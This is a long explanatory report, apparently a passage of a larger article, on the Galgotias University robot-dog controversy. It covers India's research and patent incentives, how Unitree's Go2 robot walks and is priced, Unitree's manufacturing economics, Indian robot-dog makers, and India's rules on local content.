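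Low investment could still help explain why neither of them had an Indian robot dog to show, but funding for robot makers would matter more here than spending on data centres or language models. The figures for venture capital, processors and public spending were available before the expo opened, and they would support the same conclusions about India and China even if the university had credited Unitree on its stand.

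## The gap with China in research, and what universities are rewarded for

The argument that scarcity leads institutions to chase appearances applies most directly to research. Invezz points out that India spends little on research and companies fund little university work, so universities depend on tuition fees and government budgets. They respond by favouring what is "cheap to show and easy to count", such as new centres, partnership agreements and AI degrees, over laboratories and research supervision, which cost more and take years to produce results.

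The argument depends on two assumptions, that India does much less research than China and that Indian universities gain more from looking innovative than from doing research. Either could be true without the other, since a country could have honest universities or reward showmanship however much money it has for research.

### Research spending

India spends about 0.64% of its GDP on research and development, and China spends about 2.6%. Based on the World Bank's 2024 GDP figures of $3.9 trillion for India and $18.7 trillion for China, India spends about $25 billion a year and China about $490 billion, nearly 20 times as much. India's dollar amount is only an estimate because its percentage dates from 2020–21. Adjusting for India's lower prices would roughly halve the ratio, but the gap would still be wider than the one in AI venture capital.

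Businesses accounted for about 41% of Indian research spending in 2020–21, according to the science ministry's statistics, with private companies contributing 36.4% and state-owned companies 4.4%. Invezz, citing the government's Economic Survey, gives the 41% total, while some sources give 36%, which covers only private companies. In China, businesses account for more than three-quarters of research spending.

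Indian universities and colleges account for less than 9% of national research spending. The central government has the largest share, and much of its money goes to defence, space and atomic energy. Most of this spending does not reach private universities that mainly teach, and they would not necessarily receive any of the extra money if the national total rose.

Galgotias itself was not short of money. Its parent society was profitable enough to pay for more research without any change in national policy.

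### Patents and researchers

The gap in AI patents is far wider than the gap in spending. Invezz cites Stanford's AI Index for 2025, which credits India with 0.37% of the world's AI patents, the United States with 14% and China with 70%. That gives China about 190 patents for every Indian one.

This difference is partly due to Chinese local governments, which subsidised patents for years and so encouraged companies and universities to seek them for inventions of little value. China also leads the United States five to one in AI patents, although the United States invests far more in AI. The ratio of 190 to one therefore exaggerates China's lead over India in useful inventions, but India would still be far behind even if most of the Chinese patents were worthless.

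India is also short of researchers. The Observer Research Foundation fellow who mentioned the robot in The Wire wrote that India has fewer AI researchers than Britain or France, although it has a fifth of the world's chip design engineers. He blamed the shortage on Indian companies' inability to match salaries in Silicon Valley and Britain. Startups also move abroad to look for funding.

Invezz reports a net AI talent migration score of -1.55 for India, based on LinkedIn profiles. This means that for every 10,000 LinkedIn members in India, about one and a half more people with AI skills left than arrived. The score is of little use for comparing India with China, where LinkedIn has closed its local service. It also counts a new graduate and a senior scientist equally, though losing the scientist does more damage because senior scientists train the next group of students.

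Naveen Garg of IIT Delhi considers this the main problem. He told Invezz that India needs more graduates with a good grounding in mathematics and computing, and many more people who can guide them in good AI research. If he is right, a shortage of supervisors may be one reason so many of the IndiaAI Mission's processors are idle, because students without guidance have trouble designing experiments that need hundreds of them.

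A senior AI engineer whom Invezz identifies only as Hardeep said his degree at the Indian Institute of Information Technology in Prayagraj gave him a good grounding in theory but did not cover transformers, the design behind modern language models. He said the cost of equipment also limited practical projects. This is one graduate's memory of a course that has probably changed since, but the institute is a specialised public one, and an ordinary engineering college would have had less to offer. In *Beyond AI Optics*, Ahuja similarly argues that advanced AI skills remain concentrated in elite institutions and that smaller colleges have few teachers who specialise in AI.

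### The case for Indian research

The government often responds to doubts about India's standing in AI by citing a ranking. At Davos in January, the head of the International Monetary Fund placed India in a second tier of AI powers. Vaishnaw, the IT minister, objected and cited Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy tool, which ranks India third, behind the United States and China.

The tool combines dozens of indicators, covering research, talent, investment, infrastructure, policy and public opinion, into a single score. Many of them are national totals, which favours India, with its 1.4 billion people and large software industry. A country can therefore rank third because it has a lot of AI activity, even if it invents little of the technology. The ranking is good evidence that India matters to the AI industry, but it does not contradict the patent figures.

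The models launched at the summit are better evidence of research ability. Sarvam trained two large language models from scratch, which requires people who can prepare enormous amounts of text and keep thousands of processors working together for weeks. India evidently has such people, though perhaps not many. Vaishnaw's claim that the sovereign models matched the big global ones on every measure is much harder to accept. Confirming it would require outside tests in Indian languages, the models' main purpose, and on the reasoning and coding tasks on which developers usually compete.

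Newslaundry's *Galgotias* (2026) describes "serious work happening" away from the Galgotias stand on the summit's third day. Its writer did not think India was outpacing China, but was heartened to see companies building systems for Indian constraints. Such work might never produce a patent or a record score, but it could be worth a lot to the people who use it.

M. Jagadesh Kumar, a former chairman of the University Grants Commission, which regulates Indian universities, went further, telling Invezz that Indian institutions "are rapidly becoming builders of AI". His examples were a government-supported centre for healthcare AI at the Indian Institute of Science and an applied AI centre announced by IIT Madras's research foundation. Both may do excellent work, but Invezz also lists new centres among the things that are easy to show, and nobody can tell whether one is productive until it has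 published results or built something. Both examples also come from institutions at the very top of India's university system.

### How appearances bring in students

Most private universities in India depend on fees, so they have to fill their places every year. Applicants and their parents can rarely judge the quality of a laboratory, so they look at rankings, accreditation grades, graduates' jobs and the university's publicity. A university that does well on these can enrol more students, and the extra fees pay for more publicity. The Pioneer's *Galgotias and the AI Impact Summit Fiasco* argues that the robot incident is better understood as a symptom of changes across Indian higher education than as the failing of one private university.

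Universities can also choose which figures to advertise. Goyal's investigation for Newslaundry found that Galgotias was 43rd among Indian universities in the QS World University Rankings for 2026, whereas the government's National Institutional Ranking Framework (NIRF) last put it in the band from 151 to 200. QS ranked only 54 Indian institutions that year, so 43rd was in the bottom quarter, but a parent who saw only the number would probably assume that QS had compared hundreds.

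Accreditation and inspections create a similar temptation, because inspectors visit briefly and rely heavily on documents the college has prepared. The Wire reports that in 2025 and early 2026 medical colleges were caught inflating their teaching staff before inspections. Law schools also faced scrutiny over exaggerated claims about graduates' jobs. These cases concern teaching rather than research, which suggests that more research funding would not stop such deception.

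Student recruitment explains the university's decision to exhibit Orion better than rankings or accreditation do. Exhibiting a robot earns no marks in either, although a famous stand could help a little in rankings that survey opinion. But a walking robot on national television is very good advertising to 17-year-olds who want to study AI. According to News Arena India, the university responded to the scandal with a rap song, Instagram reels and endorsements from influencers, which also suggests that it had young people in mind.

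### Patents that nobody has examined

Patent filings are a clearer example of how a measure of research can reward the wrong thing. The Statesman's *Galgotias filed over 2,200 patents since 2011, more than IITs combined* cites government data showing that the university has applied for 2,297 patents since 2011 and received 24, or about 1%. It has filed more than IIT Bombay (1,646), IIT Madras (1,782) or IIT Kanpur (939). In 2022–23 alone it filed 1,083, while all the IITs together filed 803.

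The Bridge Chronicle's *More Than a Meme*, citing the Times of India, gives a similar number of applications, 2,233, but only two grants. The sources may have counted grants over different periods or under different versions of the university's name. The Times of India's list ranked Galgotias third from the bottom by success rate.

These success rates are somewhat unfair to the university, because a patent can take years to grant and Galgotias filed almost half of its applications in a single year. But even leaving out that year's applications, 24 grants from the remaining 1,214 would be a rate of only 2%.

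The rules give universities a reason to file patent applications even when an invention has little chance of being granted a patent. The Indian patent office publishes most applications automatically after 18 months, but examines one only if somebody requests and pays for it. NIRF gives marks for published patents, though fewer than for granted ones, so a university can earn ranking marks from an application that no examiner has read.

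Filing patent applications is also cheap. In 2021 the government cut patent fees for educational institutions by 80%, which lowered the basic online filing fee to Rs 1,600. At that price, the 1,083 applications from 2022–23 would have cost about Rs 17 lakh, roughly what Galgotias paid for its floor space at the expo. The total was higher if the university hired patent lawyers. Patents earn few marks in NIRF, so publicity was probably the larger reward. A claim like "more patents than the IITs" looks impressive in a brochure, and Piyush Goyal, whose ministry oversees the patent office, had already publicly praised the filings.

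A university told to produce more patents can do so without inventing anything. This complicates the comparison with China, because critics use India's low share of AI patents to argue that the country invents too little. The AI Index's count is less affected because it covers granted patents, which examiners have reviewed.

### Papers that journals take back

Much the same problem arises with research papers. Universities and ranking organizations often judge researchers by how many papers they publish and how often others cite those papers. One popular measure, the h-index, is the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Govind (2025), a professor of literary studies at Manipal, argues that such measures predict little and do not suit research that takes many years. He also writes that hurried research harms students because it distracts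 their professors.

Some researchers meet the targets dishonestly. Invezz cites a 2025 study of 2,853 papers by Indian scholars that journals retracted between 2010 and 2024. More than 57% of the retractions came in the last four years of that period. The most common reasons were fake peer review (1,007 papers), plagiarism (880) and false or manipulated data (746). In fake peer review, authors or their accomplices arrange favourable reviews of the authors' own work. Better detection probably explains some of the increase, and the retracted papers are a very small share of what Indian researchers published in that period.

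The problem is concentrated in certain institutions. Science Chronicle (2026) reports that the journal Neurosurgical Review retracted 129 commentaries in early 2025, 87 of them from a single institute in Chennai. It also reports that 32 Indian universities are now in the "red flag" category of a research integrity index, up from seven. Part of the rise may come from the larger sample, since the index has grown to cover the 1,500 universities that publish the most.

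Chinese universities have had similar incentives. They paid researchers cash for papers until the government told them to stop in 2020, and journals have retracted thousands of papers by Chinese authors. China still built a strong research system because it also spent huge sums on laboratories and scientists. Bad incentives can explain why an Indian university exaggerates, but the difference in funding better explains China's lead.

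### The coronavirus paper

After the robot scandal, people online rediscovered a 2020 paper by Dharmendra Kumar of Galgotias University, "Corona Virus Killed by Sound Vibrations Produced by Thali or Ghanti: A Potential Hypothesis". A *thali* is a metal plate and a *ghanti* is a bell. On 22 March 2020, at Modi's request, Indians had made noise with such objects for five minutes to show solidarity during the pandemic. The industrialist Harsh Goenka wrote on X that his heart went out to the university's students, who would be ashamed to say where they studied.

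Jivan (2026) explains in *Thali, COVID and academic credibility* that Kumar's paper contains no experiment. Kumar did not measure how loud the plates were or test them on any virus. Kumar concluded that banging plates might kill the coronavirus after citing work suggesting that vibrations at 60 gigahertz, or 60 billion cycles a second, could inactivate a plant virus, British research on treating bone cancer with ultrasound, and a study that used microwaves against influenza. Jivan puts the sound of a plate or bell at a few hundred cycles a second. Some bells ring higher, but 60 gigahertz is still millions of times their frequency.

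Jivan grants that scientists study ways to damage viruses with ultrasound. Kumar wrongly assumed that a household object could do what precise laboratory equipment does. The paper appeared in the Journal of Molecular Pharmaceuticals and Regulatory Affairs. Jivan says its publisher, MAT Journals, is widely regarded as predatory or questionable. Predatory journals charge authors a fee and publish their work with little or no checking.

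The journal removed the paper about ten weeks after the plate-banging. *Appendix A. Articles Included in This Study*, a supplement to research on withdrawn Covid-19 papers, lists it as "Removed" on 1 June 2020. A news report on 20 February 2026 said the university had retracted the paper after the backlash, which would mean that it stood for almost six years. But the researchers collected their data in early March 2021, so the removal they recorded could not have happened in 2026. The university may have disowned the paper again that February.

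The paper's quick removal makes it weaker evidence against Galgotias. One member of staff wrote it, and it attracted little attention at first. Its online attention score in the appendix is 50, compared with more than 23,000 for a notorious retracted paper in The Lancet. Still, the paper shows how easily work carrying a university's name could get into a journal, which matters when rankings and employers count papers.

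### The "Galgotias syndrome"

In The Wire, Sanjay K. Jha gave the name "Galgotias syndrome" to a tendency in Indian institutions to exaggerate or invent innovations, put appearances and political loyalty ahead of research, and relabel imported technology under pressure to demonstrate "indigenous excellence". D'Souza (2026), in *It Took a Robo Dog to Expose the Rot in Indian Higher Education*, makes a similar argument and blames changes since 2014, when Modi became prime minister.

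Sandeep Pandey, writing for the website Counterview, traced the problem to students' earlier education. He said that cheating and plagiarism are normal and that students memorise answers to pass exams, so few learn to think for themselves. Privatisation, he argued, then added substandard colleges that pursue profit by corrupt means. He doubted that the system would reform itself, because too many people benefit from it.

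The Wire's *Galgotias University and the Robotic Race for Productive Research* makes a different complaint, that universities now chase products at the expense of concepts. On this view, the demand that universities show useful technology is part of the problem. A university that felt free to spend ten years on a difficult question would have less need of a robot for its stand. But engineering departments should sometimes build things, and Indian universities have not built too many robots.

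Explanations based on education do not easily explain why Wipro also renamed a Go2, since the company has no students to recruit or accreditation to protect. Jha's point about the pressure to look indigenous fits Wipro better than Pandey's account of exams. Both exhibitors wanted to look inventive in front of people whose business they hoped to win, at an event where the government was celebrating Indian technology.

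Defenders of Indian research reply that one private teaching university cannot represent the IITs or the Indian Institute of Science. They are right about the comparison with China, because a country's best research comes from a small number of strong institutions. A fair test would compare the IITs with China's leading universities. But Invezz points out that a few excellent institutes do not show what most campuses are like. Most Indian students will never attend an IIT, and for them the quality of universities like Galgotias matters more.

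### Attempts at reform

News Arena India reports that in 2025 the education ministry's ranking, NIRF, became the first national or global ranking to deduct marks for retracted papers. This gives universities a reason to discourage fraud, but also a reason to resist retracting bad papers, since they lose marks only if a paper is retracted. Deducting marks for patent applications that fail or that nobody asks the patent office to examine would address the problem with patents.

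Parliament created the Anusandhan National Research Foundation in 2023 to fund research, including at universities. The government planned for it to have Rs 50,000 crore over five years, but expected most of that to come from companies and donors. One of its programmes pairs strong institutes with weaker public universities, which could ease the shortage of mentors that Garg described.

In July 2025 the cabinet approved a separate fund of Rs 1 lakh crore (one trillion rupees, or about $11 billion) for research and innovation. It mainly offers companies cheap long-term loans and investment, so it is meant to raise the low business share of research spending rather than to fund university laboratories. If the government paid out the whole sum evenly over five years, India's research and development spending would rise from 0.64% of GDP to roughly 0.7%. India would get near China's 2.6% only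 if companies added a great deal of their own money. The announced total is also a poor guide to actual spending, as the slow start of the IndiaAI Mission showed.

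## How the robot works and why India imports machines like it

"Developing" a robot dog can mean building the machine, writing the software that makes it walk, or programming tasks for a robot that already walks. These take very different amounts of work. Staff at Galgotias spent a day defending the word without explaining which meaning they intended.

### Inside the Go2

The Go2 weighs about 15 kg with its battery and stands 40 cm tall. Unitree's product page, *New Creature of Embodied AI*, lists twelve motors, three for each leg. One swings the leg sideways, another moves the thigh and the last bends the knee. The strongest motor produces about 45 newton-metres of torque, enough to hold 23 kg at the end of a 20 cm lever.

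A small electric motor spins fast but with little force. Unitree therefore puts each motor in one housing with a planetary gearbox, which reduces speed and increases force, and an encoder, which measures the angle of the joint. The company says in its share-sale prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), that it shapes the gear teeth to withstand the shock of feet hitting the ground.

The robot has a wide-angle camera and a lidar that detects objects as close as 5 cm. Motion sensors inside the body measure how it tilts and turns. The standard battery lasts one to two hours, which implies an average draw of roughly 120 to 240 watts. The robot can draw about 3,000 watts in short bursts. An eight-core processor runs the software. Buyers of the research version can add a Jetson Orin, a small AI computer made by NVIDIA.

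### From a command to a step

A person steers the robot with an app or a hand controller, which sends it a speed and a direction. A program called a walking controller then works out how to move the legs, typically dozens of times a second.

In each cycle the controller reads the angles and speeds of the joints and the tilt of the body, compares the robot's movement with the command, and picks a target angle for each of the twelve joints. A faster loop then turns each target into a torque, commonly with this formula:

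torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

The first part acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper that keeps it from overshooting. Engineers set the spring's stiffness with the number Kp and the damper's strength with Kd. If somebody pushes the robot, its body tilts, the controller picks new targets in the next cycle, and a leg steps out to prevent a fall. The robot can do this without its lidar, which is more useful for avoiding obstacles and mapping the ground ahead.

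Engineers used to write walking controllers by hand from the equations of motion, and some still do. The newer method is reinforcement learning, in which a computer simulates many copies of the robot, often thousands at once, and scores their movements. A copy gains points for matching the commanded speed and loses them for falling or wasting energy. Training gradually adjusts a neural network, the program that sets the joint angles, towards movements that score well. A simulated fall does no damage, and the network can be trained on the equivalent of years of practice in a few hours.

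A controller that works in simulation can still fail on a real robot, because the simulator omits or inaccurately models things like friction and worn gears. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), a paper on a controller for a larger Unitree robot, calls this the "sim-to-real gap" and treats it as one of the main problems with the method. Developers usually narrow the gap by randomly varying the robot's weight, the floor's friction and the motors' strength during training, so that the network has to learn to walk under a range of conditions that ideally includes the real ones.

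Unitree also trains its own controllers in simulation. It credits this training for the Go2's ability to walk upside down on its front legs, roll over and climb over obstacles.

### Versions and prices

Reports of the robot's price ranged from $1,600 to Rs 3 lakh, partly because Unitree sells several versions that look almost the same. The product page gives these figures:

| Version | Price before tax and freight | Normal top speed, metres per second | Battery life | Can the buyer program it? |
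|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | $1,600 | 2.5 | 1–2 hours | No |
| Pro | $2,800 | 3.5 | 1–2 hours | No |
| X | $4,500 | 3.7 | 1–2 hours | Unclear |
| EDU | On request | 3.7 | 2–4 hours | Yes |

The last column comes mostly from the prospectus, where Unitree states that owners of the Air and Pro can only use standard commands such as walking, running and dancing, whereas EDU owners can install their own software and add hardware. Unitree does not put the X in either group there. The EDU costs far more than the other versions. *Unitree Go2 Review*, published by the reseller Robozaps, lists it at about $14,500 and a better-equipped EDU Plus at about $22,500.

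At 90 rupees to the dollar, the Air costs Rs 1.44 lakh and the Pro Rs 2.52 lakh. Signpost News' *India’s AI Summit Becomes the World’s Biggest Billboard for Chinese AI Robotics* gives Rs 1.3–2.3 lakh for the same two versions, apparently using an older exchange rate. Robozaps adds $399 to $1,000 for shipping, and the buyer also pays customs duty. The Rs 2–3 lakh that Indian online shops were charging is therefore about the expected price of an imported Air or Pro.

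The Rs 2.5 lakh that Galgotias reportedly paid is almost exactly the list price of a Pro, so the newspaper that reported it may have converted Unitree's dollar price instead of seeing an invoice. If the figure is right, the university did not buy an EDU, which would have cost around Rs 13 lakh. That would weaken the registrar's claim that the university had "worked on its development", since Unitree does not open the cheaper versions to programmers, but it would not rule the claim out, because hobbyists have published unofficial software for controlling them. The university could settle the question by naming the version it bought and showing any software its students wrote for it.

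### Building, controlling and programming a robot dog

Building the machine is the largest of the three jobs. Unitree designs the motors, gearboxes, body and electronics and has to make them work together in thousands of robots. The company released its first robot dog, Laikago, in 2017 and three more small models, AlienGo, A1 and Go1, before launching the Go2 in 2023.

Writing a walking controller takes expertise but doesn't require a factory. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained one in NVIDIA's simulation software and ran it on a Go1, the Go2's predecessor, without further training on the real robot. Their controller followed speed commands about as well as the one Unitree supplies and recovered better from large disturbances. With it, the robot reached 2 metres per second and could turn at 1.8 radians (about 100 degrees) per second. Two researchers could therefore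 match the manufacturer's controller on at least some measures, using a robot they had not built, although the Go1 dates from 2021 and they ran the comparison themselves.

Programming tasks is the easiest work to start on, because the robot can already walk. At the Asian Games in Hangzhou, one of these robot dogs carried discuses and javelins across the field. A student project might send a Go2 around a building to photograph pressure gauges and report any reading that looks wrong. The student would have to work on navigation, image recognition and how the robot should respond to a closed door, all useful things to learn. The surveillance that Singh described to DD News, however, need not have involved any development. Unitree advertises that an owner can map an area with the lidar and an app, then set a path for the robot to walk.

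Universities around the world buy robots for this kind of work. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* notes that researchers who use reinforcement learning typically choose smaller, cheaper models, and names two of Unitree's as examples. The University of Melbourne's page for users of its robot dog calls it a "consumer-grade interactive robot". Few departments would gain anything by designing a robot's legs before teaching a class on navigation.

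Crediting the manufacturer is also normal. The Latvian research institute EDI's web page for its Go2 explains what the EDU version is for and links to Unitree for the specifications. Researchers also credit the manufacturer when the software is entirely their own. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) presents a new walking controller tested on a Go2, and in the acknowledgements the researchers thank Unitree and Tencent AI Arena for providing the robot.

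An honest label at the Galgotias stand could have read: "Orion, a Unitree Go2 made in Hangzhou, China. Our students programmed it to patrol this hall." If the students had not programmed anything yet, the second sentence could have listed the courses that would use the robot. The university could have kept the name Orion, and visitors would have known which work was the university's.

### How Unitree made robot dogs cheap

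The cheapest Go2 cost 9,997 yuan (about $1,400) when Unitree launched it in China, down from 16,000 yuan for the cheapest Go1 two years earlier. In August, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, told investors that the company keeps prices low by designing and making the most important parts itself, which saves money and lets it change designs quickly, and by producing in volume, which gives it more bargaining power with suppliers (Zheng, 2026, *宇树科技IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*).

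The company's accounts broadly support him. Unitree sold 3,121 quadrupeds in 2023, 7,136 in 2024 and 23,037 in 2025. The average price, which includes large industrial models, fell from about 38,300 yuan to 30,300. But the gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of making the robot, rose from 43.7% to 56.7%, so Unitree was clearly not selling its robot dogs at a loss to win customers. These figures imply that the average cost of making a quadruped fell by almost 40%, from about 21,500 yuan to 13,100, though part of that fall may be because small robots made up a larger share of sales.

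Workers assemble Unitree's robots mostly by hand, so the savings did not come from an expensive automated factory. At the end of 2025, the company's production machinery was worth only 11 million yuan (about $1.6 million) on its books. Unitree spent 68 million yuan on outsourced labour that year. It buys less important parts from other companies and outsources jobs such as moulding plastic and mounting chips on circuit boards.

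Unitree can work this way because it has many suppliers to choose from. The suppliers it names include metalworking and precision manufacturing companies in its own province of Zhejiang and electronics companies in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Its five largest suppliers accounted for less than a quarter of its purchases in 2025. A startup in a region with fewer such companies would have to wait longer for parts, pay more for small orders or make more parts itself.

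The Chinese state helped, though mostly not with cash. In 2023, seventeen government departments issued a plan to spread robots through industry and services and double the number of robots per manufacturing worker between 2020 and 2025. A robotics fund backed by the Beijing government owned nearly 4% of Unitree in May 2025. Public bodies are also customers, and Hangzhou's fire and rescue service owed Unitree 2.5 million yuan at the end of 2025. The government grants that Unitree reports as one-off income came to about 3% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 1% a year later. These figures exclude any regular grants and tax breaks, but direct subsidy looks too small to explain the price of a Go2.

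Unitree spent 265 million yuan (about Rs 340 crore) on research and development from 2023 to 2025, slightly less than the Rs 350 crore that Galgotias said it was investing in AI. An Indian conglomerate could easily afford that much. The total excludes manufacturing costs, and money alone would not provide the suppliers or the seven years of work before the Go2. Even so, these figures make a shortage of national wealth a poor explanation for why India has no company like Unitree.

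### Unitree's latest results

Unitree has continued to grow since its shares began trading in August. Chen (2026) reports in *Unitree Robotics posts 56% revenue growth in first nine months of 2026* that revenue from January to September was 1.82 billion yuan ($273 million), more than in all of 2025.

Hu (2026), in *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*, reports that Unitree's third-quarter net profit fell by 17% from a year earlier to 113 million yuan, although revenue rose by 70% to 665 million. The main reason was research spending, which rose to three and a half times its year-earlier level as the company hired researchers and paid for computing to train AI models for its robots. Selling costs for the first nine months also tripled to 230 million yuan. The shares were at 666 yuan at midday on 29 October, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%*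 (2026). That was more than four times the issue price but well below their peak of 1,100.

Unitree's sales are also weak evidence that its robots are useful in industry. Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) reports that customers use the robots mainly for commercial shows and research, and not yet on a large scale in production. Drawing a crowd at an exhibition is therefore one of the main reasons people buy these machines, in China as well as in India.

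### Robot dogs made in India

Indian companies also build robot dogs. On 17 November, nine months after the AI Impact Summit, three of these companies raced their robots at the Bengaluru Tech Summit, a trade event run by the state of Karnataka. Rediff's *Indian Quadruped Robots Showcase Advanced Capabilities At Bengaluru Tech Summit* (2026) reports that the robots competed to complete one lap of a special track in the shortest time.

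General Autonomy's Param won, with a top speed of 4.3 metres per second. The company develops quadrupeds and humanoids, mainly for defence, and also suggests using Param for entertainment. xTerra Robotics entered Dhav, an industrial and security surveillance robot that can map its surroundings in 3D and detect structural defects. Strider Robotics, a startup that developed at the Indian Institute of Science, came third with M3, which can carry heavier loads. The company first designed M3 for defence but now also offers it for industrial monitoring.

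Param's top speed is close to that of the Go2, which reaches 3.7 metres per second normally and about 5 in laboratory tests. This is encouraging, but speed over one lap is little evidence of cost or reliability. Umakant Soni, co-founder of the race's organiser, Bharat1.ai, set a modest standard. In *General Autonomy wins the race* (2026), a press release that Business Standard published, he says the result mattered less than the fact that three homegrown companies could "compete without breaking down".

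The release gives the length of the race, 100 metres, but no prices, sales figures or lists of imported parts, all of which buyers would need to compare the robots with a Go2. Sales figures would be especially useful, because a company that has delivered hundreds of robots has had to solve problems that a company with a few good prototypes may not have met. Even Deep Robotics, a much smaller Chinese rival of Unitree, sold 4,195 four-legged and wheel-legged robots between 2023 and 2025, according to Unitree's prospectus.

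The Indian companies also seem to be aiming at different customers. Defence forces and factories may pay a high price for a robot that can carry equipment over rough ground, and armies have a security reason to avoid Chinese machines. A college that wants a robot for students to program has a smaller budget and no such security concern. Signpost News argues that India is strong in software but imports the hardware when a robot has to move in the real world. This seems right for robots used in teaching, where an Indian company would struggle to match the price of a product Unitree already makes by the thousand.

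### How much India imports

Arguments about Indian robotics often cite claims that the country imports 70–95% of its robot components and holds 1.6% of the world's robotics patents. Neither figure is easy to trace to a primary source. The range for components is so wide that it probably mixes different kinds of robot, or counts parts in some cases and measures their value in others. Most of a robot's parts could be Indian-made brackets, screws and covers, while imported motors and chips make up most of its cost.

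Official accounts agree that India's robotics industry depends heavily on imports, but they give no figures. The IT ministry's draft robotics strategy lists high import dependence, costly hardware and too little investment in research among the obstacles, according to *Future ready MeitY releases the draft national strategy on robotics*. DQIndia's *India outlines strategic roadmap for self-reliant robotics and physical AI* reports that a later government review found a high dependence on imported precision components. KNN India adds that participants pointed to gaps in sensors and actuators, the motor units that move a robot's joints. CNA's *India showcases robotics ambitions at Bengaluru Tech Summit* (2026) also names funding and imported components as problems for Indian startups. The dependence is well established, but the percentages are not safe to repeat. A better estimate would need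 a priced parts list from each manufacturer.

The patent share matters less, even if it is accurate, because a country's share of robotics patents is a poor guide to whether it can build robots. In January 2026 Unitree held 262 patents worldwide, but only 20 were Chinese invention patents, which protect technical ideas rather than shapes or minor improvements. The company said it had filed few applications because it wanted to keep its technology secret.

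Imported actuators are hard to replace with Indian ones because actuators are cheap only when made in large numbers. Unitree produced 26,032 quadrupeds in 2025, which needed more than 300,000 motors at twelve each. An Indian company making 100 robots a year would need 1,200, too few to justify a production line. It can import motors, pay a local workshop a high price for each one, or make its own slowly. An Indian motor manufacturer would probably also have to sell to makers of drones or factory robots before it could offer a robot dog company a good price.

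### What counts as Indian

No official rule defines when an exhibitor or advertiser may call a robot "indigenous". The closest is a rule for government purchases, the Public Procurement (Preference to Make in India) Order of 2017, as revised in 2020. It classifies suppliers by local content, the percentage of a product's value that is not imported. Suppliers with at least 50% are in Class I and get preference, those with 20–50% are in Class II, and those below 20% count as non-local. The most favoured category in the Defence Acquisition Procedure of 2020 requires Indian design as well as at least 50% Indian content.

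A resold Go2 would fail under either rule. The government has also clarified that sellers of imported products cannot count services such as transport, installation and training as local content, so a dealer could not raise the robot's local content by adding a training course. But the procurement order would not have applied to Galgotias, a private university. It also exempts purchases under Rs 5 lakh, so even a public college could buy an Air or a Pro without having to follow the order.

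A percentage is useful for awarding contracts but gives odd results as a definition. If an Indian startup sells a robot for Rs 10 lakh that contains Rs 6 lakh of imported parts, the robot's local content is 40%. Raising the price to Rs 13 lakh without changing the robot increases the figure to 54% and moves the startup into Class I. The formula also ignores who designed the robot. A company that assembles a foreign design from local parts could score higher than one that designed its own robot but had to import the motors.

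Demanding 100% would not make sense either, because even Unitree, whose Go2 is universally accepted as a Chinese robot, would probably fall short. Unitree says that imports make up about 20% of the materials it buys. Those imports equal roughly 9% of its 2025 revenue, so the company as a whole would score around 90% under the Indian formula, or less if some of its Chinese-made parts contain foreign chips.

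It would be reasonable to call a robot Indian-designed only if its body and walking controller were designed in India, at least half of its value came from India, and its main imported parts were publicly listed. A robot with Chinese motors could meet this standard while its maker worked on replacing the motors.

### Proposals to reduce imports

The government review recommended financial incentives for companies that make robot components in India. It also proposed a shared national dataset for training robots in places such as Indian farms and hospitals. Samir Kamat, who heads the government's defence research organisation, urged India to develop its own design and simulation tools. These would address a dependence on foreign software that does not appear in a parts list, since an Indian robot may well learn to walk in NVIDIA's simulator.

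The evidence from Unitree favours incentives for components over a subsidy for finished robots, because cheap parts would help every Indian robot maker. NDTV draws a similar lesson from China, which built up component makers and testing facilities as well as robot companies until costs fell for small manufacturers too. The proposal's weakness is demand. If Indian robot makers order only a few thousand motors a year, a subsidised factory will have to export or depend on the subsidy.

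Government purchasing could supply some of that demand. According to KNN India, the review called for "calibrated public procurement". The government could, for example, set a target for the share of robots that public bodies buy from Indian companies. A startup with a guaranteed order can hire staff, negotiate with suppliers and learn from the failures its customers report. Unitree's sales to a fire service show that public customers can help a young robot company.

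The case against targets is strongest in universities. A department that had to buy Indian robots would probably get fewer of them for the same money, and its students would lose access to the software and published research developed around Unitree's machines. Some of those students might otherwise have founded robot companies. A supplier with guaranteed buyers also has less reason to cut its prices. A target would reward the kind of relabelling seen at the expo unless inspectors opened the robots and checked the parts.

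These objections are weaker for the armed forces and the police. A robot dog carries cameras and maps the places it walks through, and the Go2 can connect to an online service that updates its software. A buyer worried about spying or sabotage may sensibly pay more for a robot whose software it can inspect. General Autonomy and Strider also built first for the armed forces and the police, so a target limited to security work would support existing companies and leave colleges free to buy whatever teaches their students best.
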